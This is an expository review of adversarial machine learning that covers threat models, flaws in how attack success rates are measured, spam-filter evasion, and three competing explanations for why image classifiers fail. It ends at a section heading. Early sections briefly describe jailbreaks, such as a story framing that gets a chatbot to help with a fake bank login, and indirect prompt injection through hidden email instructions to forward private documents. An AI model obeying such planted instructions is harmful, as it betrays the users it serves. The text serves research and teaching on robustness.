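# Do accumulated attacks on AI models add up to an understanding of why the models fail?

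## Attacks, defenses and explanations: the terms of the question

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can cause failures in systems that learn from data, and how to prevent those failures. These systems include spam filters, programs that recognize objects in photographs, and the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2013, researchers have published thousands of papers on attacks and defenses, but far fewer that try to explain why the attacks work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has struggled to fully understand why the vulnerabilities exist, even in simple models. Whether the attacks add up to an understanding depends on what counts as understanding.

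### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The usual illustration is a stop sign with small alterations that cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among the well-known cases.

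A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help with a fake bank login page, then help when the user presents the request as part of a story.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and these make the model act against the user's intent. For example, an assistant that summarizes email might open a message containing an instruction, invisible to the user, to forward private documents to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types.

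### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers want any error, while others want a particular one. The writer of a malicious program, for example, needs a detector to pass it as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, argues that without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim that a defense works or almost any experiment can. This reason for specifying a threat model also applies outside security.

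An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals completely, while one with black-box access can only send it queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defense works, and to keep secret at most something small and replaceable, like a key. A defense that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

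For images, the limit on what the attacker may change is usually a single number, the perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε. A common choice for D is the largest change to any one pixel, and a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels that most image files use. The budget gives robustness an exact definition, the average over test images of

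max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula gives the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause, averaged over all images. Finding the worst change exactly is usually intractable, so researchers estimate it by running attacks, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

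The result of testing a defense depends on the choice of attack. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks that predate the defense. These were tuned against older defenses and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since the defender has to show that no attack works, and the failure of some old attacks is poor evidence of that.

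Jailbreaks have no natural limit on how much the attacker can change the input. In image attacks, as Rando and colleagues point out, mistaking a picture for a dog is only an interesting error if the picture still shows a cat, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. With a jailbreak, a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so researchers let the attacker write almost anything. As a result, they no longer have a common limit, ε, under which to compare defenses.

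### From spam filters to chatbots

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) showed how a spammer could best alter a message to get it past a filter, assuming the spammer knew the filter completely. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption as unrealistic, an early step toward the study of black-box access. In 2013 and 2014, Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks misclassify images. Many later papers date the field from that discovery, and Biggio and Roli complain that some of this work rediscovered phenomena that earlier researchers had explored at length.

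From 2017 to 2020, researchers repeatedly broke proposed defenses. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defenses to be incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks. From 2023 attention moved to jailbreaks of language models. Rando and colleagues find these problems harder to define, solve and measure than the earlier ones, and fear another decade without meaningful progress.

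The best-known count of this literature comes from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), in a reading guide last updated in November 2019, said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. The continuation adds papers every week using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, so counts from before and after the change may not match exactly. Carlini called his list unfiltered, and its length measures only research activity.

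### What an attack paper can deliver

At a minimum, an attack paper can prove that a failure exists. One altered stop sign that a model misreads is enough, without measuring how often the attack works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept this use of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, but criticize papers that go on to compare numbers.

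Such comparisons matter when a paper offers a better way to cause a known failure. Papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a search for certain words, or another language model. The definition of an attempt also varies, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how misleading this can be. In one published comparison on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, a method that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89 percent and a rival method scored 31 percent. The first method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival drew only one. If a request succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

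As a baseline, they also sent a small Llama 2 model harmful requests without any jailbreak. They took the requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, at a setting that makes responses highly random. Their judge found at least one success for 83 percent of the requests, while the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had scored 88 percent. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may have come from repeated attempts.

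Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Two models can have the same true attack success rate and still get different scores from a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both. Suppose the true rate is 50 percent. If the judge recognizes 90 percent of successes on the first model and mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes, it reports a rate of 60 percent. If it recognizes 76 percent of successes on the second model and mistakes 16 percent of failures for successes, it reports 46 percent, so the second model looks safer. A higher success rate is therefore only weak evidence that an attack is better, and it is no evidence of why the attack works.

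The last thing a paper can deliver is an explanation of the failure, which is easy to confuse with a good method of attack. Tramèr and colleagues observe that earlier papers that broke defenses concentrated on the end result, and they describe instead how to arrive at an attack. This is an advance on thirteen separate proofs of failure, and a reader can learn from it why a given defense failed. It does not explain why the network behind the defense has adversarial examples in the first place.

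### Four tests of an explanation

Four working tests help to tell an explanation from a description of what happened:

1. It predicts failures that nobody has yet seen.
2. Changing the supposed cause changes the failure.
3. It covers attacks that played no part in building it.
4. It specifies when the failure will not occur.

Prediction and coverage overlap, but an account can cover an old attack of a different type even if no one has used the account to predict a new one. Carlini and colleagues ask that some experiment be able to contradict the claims made for a defense. Requiring an explanation to specify when the failure will not occur applies the same standard to explanations. An account that allows any model to fail at any time explains no result, because it is consistent with all of them.

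Early spam filters are simple enough to show the tests at work. A naive Bayes filter, the standard kind in 2004, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word then carries a score,

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

which is positive for words typical of spam and negative for innocent ones. The filter adds up the scores in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The proposed explanation of its failures is that the filter adds up evidence word by word on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the words, while the sender is free to choose them.

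The programmer Paul Graham concluded from this arithmetic, in *So Far, So Good* (2003), that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. They were already trying both. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers invented the trick of putting the whole message inside a picture. The text filter then found hardly any bad words, so the trick was an example of Graham's second method, even though it looked quite different.

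Dalvi and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the supposed cause. Their collection held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and the filter missed 94 of the spam messages when there was no attacker. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, so the explanation also covers an attack that adds no words. They then built a filter that does not assume spammers leave the words unchanged. For each message that looks innocent, the filter also estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack and 164 under the synonym attack.

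The theory also identifies messages that the attacker cannot profitably disguise. Suppose a spam message that gets through is worth 20 units to its sender and each added word costs one. If the message's total is 40 points above the threshold and no available word lowers it by more than 1.5, then 20 words, the most worth adding, would lower it by at most 30, so the spammer gains nothing by trying. According to a lemma by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer leaves a message alone if the greatest reduction per unit of cost is smaller than the distance to the threshold divided by the value of success. An experimenter could check this prediction for each message.

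Plausible causes can also fail these tests. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added common English words to a short spam message and tested two filters on 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate. Wittel and Wu suspected that this happened because the filter's training data had not included the original message, so they added the message to the data and repeated the test. The number dropped to 735 with 100 added words, but all 1,000 still got through with 200, so missing training data was at most a small part of the cause.

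### Two hard cases

Suppose that an attack works on every model anyone tries, and nobody knows why. It supports one prediction, that it will work on the next model too. Otherwise it does poorly on the tests, because it comes with no proposed cause that an experimenter could change, covers no other attack, and gives no conditions under which a model would be safe. It is a proof of failure that covers unusually many models. It still has scientific value, because it is evidence against any explanation that attributes the failure to a peculiarity of one model.

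An attack that works only sometimes can be more useful for finding a cause. The other filter in Wittel and Wu's experiment, CRM114, let none of the altered messages through. An experimenter can compare two filters that respond differently to the same attack, and Wittel and Wu propose varying the features and the learning algorithm to find out what makes a filter vulnerable. They did not run that experiment, so their result shows that the vulnerability has limits but not what those limits are.

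In the opposite case, a correct explanation of a failure yields no defense, and naive Bayes comes close to this. Wittel and Wu remark that SpamBayes under attack does exactly what its designers intended, which is to class a message with many good words and few bad ones as legitimate. A filter that stopped weighing words this way would no longer be that kind of filter. The improved filter of Dalvi and colleagues cut misses from 481 to 93, but that was against a spammer who did not know the filter had changed. When they let both sides keep adapting, the improved filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never settled. The spammer adds the most innocent-looking words, which then become common in spam. The retrained filter stops treating them as innocent, so the spammer drops them, and a round later they look innocent again.

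None of this counts against the diagnosis, because the four tests concern the failure, not its repair. The account of how the filter weighs words also explains why attackers and defenders keep repeating the same moves.

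## Why image classifiers fail: three explanations

The failures of a naive Bayes spam filter are easy to trace because anyone can inspect its list of words and scores. An image classifier has no such list. It is a neural network, a stack of layers that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and pass them on. The weights come from training rather than from a designer, and researchers have had to infer the cause of the classifier's failures from experiments. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) list several proposed causes, including that networks are too nonlinear, that they are too linear, and that they had too few training examples. They complain that none of these is a simple, intuitive explanation that an experiment can test.

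That judgment is too harsh, because other researchers have tested two of the ideas on the list and a third that came later. The first is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. The second is that they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data, and the third is that they store more features than they have room for.

### Linearity

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fooled every network they studied on every image they tried, using changes that were hard to see. They had no firm explanation, but guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the space of possible images. These pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that every image has one nearby.

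Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the guess with a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative but misclassifies every rational number and no others. A number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it that the rule gets wrong. They then ask why training would ever produce such a strange rule.

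The original measurements already gave a reason to doubt the pocket explanation. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked linear classifiers, which separate classes with flat boundaries and so have no room for pockets. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, a typical change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought one linear classifier's accuracy to zero. Two small neural networks needed similar changes, of 0.058 and 0.065.

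Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, dropped the pockets and started from the linear case. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker who may change each input by at most ε adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then moves the score in the same direction. Input i contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

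ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight. No other change within the budget moves the score further. Since ε limits each input separately, it stays the same as images get larger, while the shift grows in proportion to n.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and an attacker changes each input by 1/255, one brightness step. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the weighted sum shifts by (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The two changes are equally hard to see, but the first has almost 400 times the effect. Early researchers were puzzled that networks tolerate random noise but fail under much smaller deliberate changes, and this difference explains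 why.

Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack on a linear model should therefore work on a network too. Their attack measures the slope of the loss L at the original image and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of L at x).

The attack usually succeeded. It would usually have failed if networks were wildly nonlinear, because the slope at the starting point would then be a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, a network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, another network got 87.15 percent wrong with ε at 0.1. When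 the researchers varied ε along the attack direction, errors appeared in broad, continuous ranges rather than in pockets.

The explanation's prediction therefore came true. The explanation also held up fairly well when the researchers changed the supposed cause, linearity. They tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds only to inputs close to certain stored points. The one-step attack still caused errors on 55.4 percent of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2 percent. This support is limited because such networks generalize poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions to fit even their training data well.

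Tanay and Griffin argue that having many inputs does not by itself let small changes have large effects. The shift in the classifier's score grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score itself, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, which keeps the ratio between them constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, 51 times as many inputs, and training a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99 percent of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. Enlarged images are a special case, because neighboring pixels mostly repeat each other, but the result shows that vulnerability need not grow with the number of inputs.

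They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half gray, at which point a person would also place the image between the two classes.

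The formula for the shift is still correct here, but it leaves out how far the score has to move. With equal weights on the right half, going from black to white changes the score by the sum of those weights, so the attacker needs an ε of 0.5 to get halfway. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if its weights add up to a lot in directions that make little difference to what the picture shows. Linearity alone does not explain why training would produce such weights, so it does not specify when the failure will not occur.

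Tanay and Griffin propose that classifiers fail because their boundaries are tilted. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the training images hardly vary without losing accuracy, but this brings the boundary very close to the images. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced both the tilt and the vulnerability.

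Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear account more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), five years after it was first proposed. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. A network of such units is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions and changes slope at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to compute every border that a straight line through the input space crosses, and applied it to the line from an image to its one-step adversarial counterpart. If the linear account were literally true, both images would lie in the same region, and the line would cross no borders.

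The attack line crossed many borders between regions. On MNIST, the borders were 1.36 times as dense along that line as along a line in a random direction, taking the median over images. The account could still have held if the slope had stayed about the same across regions, but the slopes along the attack line differed from the slope at the start by more than 250 percent on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured networks made more robust by other researchers' methods. Along a line of the same length, these had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead expected that resisting attack would require less linear models. Nobody has established whether greater linearity causes the robustness or results from it, but if the more robust networks are more linear, too much linearity can hardly be the main defect.

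The arithmetic of many small, aligned changes still holds despite these objections. A one-step attack succeeds if the loss rises overall between the two images. Rough agreement between the slopes is enough for that, so the slope doesn't have to be constant. The attack's success was therefore weaker evidence for linearity than it first appeared.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label. People recognize a dog by its ears and tail, but if a faint texture also tends to appear in images of dogs, the classifier is rewarded just as much for using that.

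Their definitions make this exact for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

average of [ min y × f(x + δ), over all permitted changes δ ] > 0.

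A non-robust feature is useful but does not meet this second condition. Suppose that for some texture, y × f(x) averages 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8 without visibly changing the picture. The average under attack is then −0.5, so the texture points to the wrong class.

If this is how attacks work, an adversarial perturbation is more than noise that happens to upset one network. A change that makes a network classify a dog as a cat would contain something that really does go with cats. It should then be possible to learn what cats look like, well enough to recognize ordinary photographs of them, from pictures of other things with such changes added. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in four steps:

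1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labeled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and changed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They labeled the altered image with the target class, so that to a person it looked simply mislabeled.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

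They chose the target class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same target. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| What the network learned from | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
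| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harsher condition because, if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of dogs will misclassify clean pictures of dogs. The new network was still right 43.7 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent that guessing would score on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations. Few people would have expected this without the explanation, which makes it the most impressive prediction from any of the three explanations.

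Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the supposed cause, fragile patterns in the training data. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks recomputed against it as it trains, and used it to rebuild the training images so that they contained mainly the features that this network used. A new network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks, was considerably more robust than usual, so removing the fragile patterns seemed to remove much of the vulnerability.

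The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. To test this, he trained a linear model that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label images, it classified 23.5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust features account for a substantial part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88 percent, but that matches the original paper's figure for the reduced ImageNet, and its figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 percent. After training on the fixed-rule images, his model scored 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing. The leak therefore weakens the random-label result but not the fixed-rule result.

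Another objection was that the second network might be copying the first. Engineers often train one network to imitate another, a method known as distillation, and the labels in this experiment come from the first network's mistakes. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lai, Dong and Jin, 2023) attributes the objection to Wallace and reports the reply that only non-robust features could pass from one network to the other in this way. The reply is reasonable, since whatever the second network learned does work on clean photographs, but it leaves open how much the first network's training determined which patterns the second could learn.

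Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still classify the image correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time, but only 0.8 percent of them worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 percent of ordinary attacks. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 23.7 percent when he used ordinary attacks.

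Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which he could find no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white with a little noise in the pixels, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve the problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fit nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. In this case, the network became fragile because it was trained to fit wrong labels.

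Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features, and their paper does say this in a footnote. They added that his result supports their account in one respect, because the attacks from which a new network learned nothing also failed against other networks. Their reply is fair, but it limits the explanation to the adversarial examples that the usual search methods find and leaves others unexplained.

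Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every data set has non-robust features by this standard. Ilyas and colleagues concede part of the point. They note, crediting Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that one can make a "useful, non-robust feature" by adding a robust feature to a useless fragile one. But they reply that such artificial features could not have produced their results, because a network trained on them would not have learned to classify clean images. Their experiments are in that sense more convincing than their definitions. Still, a definition that applies to every data set cannot be used to identify the safe ones, so with this explanation, too, it is hard to specify when the failure will not occur.

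Four years later Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns are useful in general or only to networks that learn from labels. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, following the earlier method. Then they trained networks in four ways, one with labels and three self-supervised. A self-supervised network learns from the images alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. They scored each set by dividing the accuracy it produced by the accuracy ordinary images produced under the same kind of training.

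On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a second set of photographs, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134, but non-robust features scored 0.645 there when training used labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks, and these did not carry over to other kinds of training either.

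The fragile patterns a network picks up depend on what it is trained to do. This counts against the idea that any learner would find them in the data. It does not refute the original claim, which was about learning from labels, and the patterns do predict the labels of photographs that the network has never seen.

The other result from Li and colleagues weakens this explanation more. They repeated the experiment with rebuilt images and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the original study used. With an attack budget of 4/255, a network trained with labels on the rebuilt images classified only about 12 percent of attacked images correctly in one test, and most of the self-supervised networks had almost no robustness. Li and colleagues note that training details make a large difference. Still, removing fragile features from the data reduces the vulnerability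 far less than it first seemed to, and they infer that part of the cause lies in the model.

### Superposition

The third explanation comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and concerns how a network stores its features. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 20 units has a 20-dimensional space, so it has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But the layer can represent 100 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one image.

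The cost is interference. Write fᵢ for the direction of feature i, as an arrow of length 1, and aᵢ for how active the feature is. The state of the layer is the sum of all the arrows, each multiplied by its activity. To read off feature j, the next layer measures how far this state points along fⱼ, and the result is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (fᵢ · fⱼ).

The dot product fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap between two directions and is zero if they are at right angles. The second term, the interference, is small on ordinary images because few features are active and their overlaps partly cancel. The network can also learn a threshold that sets small readings to zero.

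An attacker can choose changes that do not cancel. If the attacker raises each interfering feature i by a small amount δᵢ, the reading of target feature j moves by the sum of δᵢ × (fᵢ · fⱼ). If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.01, the reading moves by 400 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.4. The length of the perturbation is √(400 × 0.01²), or 0.2. A perturbation of the same length applied only to the target feature would move the reading by 0.2. If the 400 small changes had random signs, the typical effect would be about 0.02. A threshold of 0.1 would remove an effect of that size but let most of the attack through.

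Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can make networks more vulnerable to attack, though they were studying something else. Their models are tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. As the features became sparser and the models began to use superposition, vulnerability to attack rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. They point out that more training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. They hesitated to say how far these results apply to real networks. Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy models, but eliminating it required attacks 80 percent as large as the input.

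Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this observation in a series of experiments. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. They could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied how often each feature was active, from always to one time in ten, and trained 30 models across that range. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the type of attack Elhage and colleagues had used.

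Making features sparser also changes the inputs used to test the models, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this distortion should work against their result, because fewer active features give an attacker fewer ways to fool the model. When they reversed the experiment, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In an example they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

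Vulnerability did not always rise with superposition. At one level of sparsity, the models' features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and vulnerability to the stronger attack dropped. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the total, but they have no formula for predicting vulnerability from the pattern.

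To get evidence from real networks, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a moderate-size image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true list of features in such a network, so they couldn't count features per dimension. They instead used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. More superposition should make the reconstruction worse. With the number of active features held fixed, reconstructions were consistently better for the more robust versions of ResNet18, as Gorton and Lewis had predicted.

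They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 on average, an image altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and an image altered by a many-step attack activated 351. The many-step result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But one-step attacks cause errors too, so a surge of active features in the last stage cannot be essential to the failure.

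In real networks, these experiments show causation only from robustness to superposition, but the explanation needs superposition to cause vulnerability. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the superposition and measure the effect on vulnerability. Changing the sparsity of the data changes superposition in a toy model, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to change it directly in a real network. Instead, they used networks with different amounts of robustness and observed what seemed to be a change in superposition. Adversarial training might reduce both vulnerability and superposition without either causing the other.

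The measurement is also indirect. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no explanation for the better reconstructions except superposition. Another possible explanation is that the activity of robust networks varies along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

Superposition does well on coverage. Gorton and Lewis list six facts that it could explain, including why perturbations look like noise (they raise many unrelated features at once) and why robust networks are less accurate (they have less capacity). Most of these facts were known beforehand, so fitting them is weaker support than a new prediction would be. Superposition also provides a clear condition for safety, which the other two explanations lack. If the features do not overlap, an attacker has no interference to exploit. Until someone can measure the overlaps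 in a real network, though, this condition is useful only in toy models.

### Do the explanations compete?

The three explanations mostly answer different questions. Linearity is about how small changes add up to a large one, non-robust features are about what the network has learned to respond to, and superposition is about how it stores what it has learned. All three could be true of the same failure. The interference sum uses the same arithmetic as the shift in a linear score, with overlaps in place of weights. Superposition could therefore explain why a trained network has so many small weights for an attacker to exploit together, which the linear account left unexplained.

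In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the second and third explanations. He decided in advance which features were robust in the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0, to serve as strong, robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2, to serve as weak, non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two sparsest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

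The match is perfect partly because of how Elimadi set up the experiment. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore easily overwrite a weak feature, so a model gains little by storing one. The model also had to reconstruct the input, not classify it, so "non-robust" here means weak. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that predicts a label but that an attacker can reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation. He also limited the main experiments to a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. The result shows that the two explanations can fit together in one model, but not that they do so in an image classifier.

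The two accounts disagree about how robust a network would be if it had enough room to give every feature its own direction. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, this network should be far more robust than an ordinary one, but if the main cause is that fragile patterns predict labels, the extra room should make little difference, because training would still reward the network for using those patterns. The accounts also differ over the mislabeled images. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the perturbations contain fragile patterns from the data, while Gorton and Lewis suggest that they contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. Deciding between the accounts would take an experiment that changes superposition in a real classifier without changing its training data, and nobody yet knows how to run one.

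Even if one of the three explanations proved clearly better than the others, it would not cover every case. In Nakkiran's problem with black and white images, a linear classifier is safe from attack, the data has no obvious fragile pattern, and a network needs to store only one feature, brightness. Yet the network he trained to fit the wrong labels was extremely easy to fool.

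## How defenses for image classifiers were broken

Researchers began building defenses against adversarial examples before they agreed on an explanation for them. Some based their defenses on one of the proposed explanations, while others tried to clean up altered images or detect them. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) estimated that each of the three leading machine-learning conferences had recently received 50 to 100 papers on defenses. Other researchers then broke most of the defenses they attacked.

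### What counts as a break

Defenders claim that a model will keep a certain accuracy under attack, such as 90 percent on images that an attacker may change by up to 0.031 per pixel. An attack breaks the defense if it stays within the defenders' stated threat model and still pushes accuracy far below the claimed figure. Accuracy does not have to reach zero, though Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to the level of an undefended model for most of the thirteen defenses they attacked.

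An attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that is claimed to withstand a total change of 1.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Someone might fool it by changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by just under 0.1, for a total change of up to about 5.5 (0.1 × √3,072). This attack would not contradict the claim, but it would be worth publishing because it would show that the defense may be of little practical use.

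Attackers can make mistakes too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had invalidated their results by producing changes ten times larger than the defense allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. A corrected attack still broke the defense, cutting its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 percent to 11 percent.

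### Searching for an adversarial example

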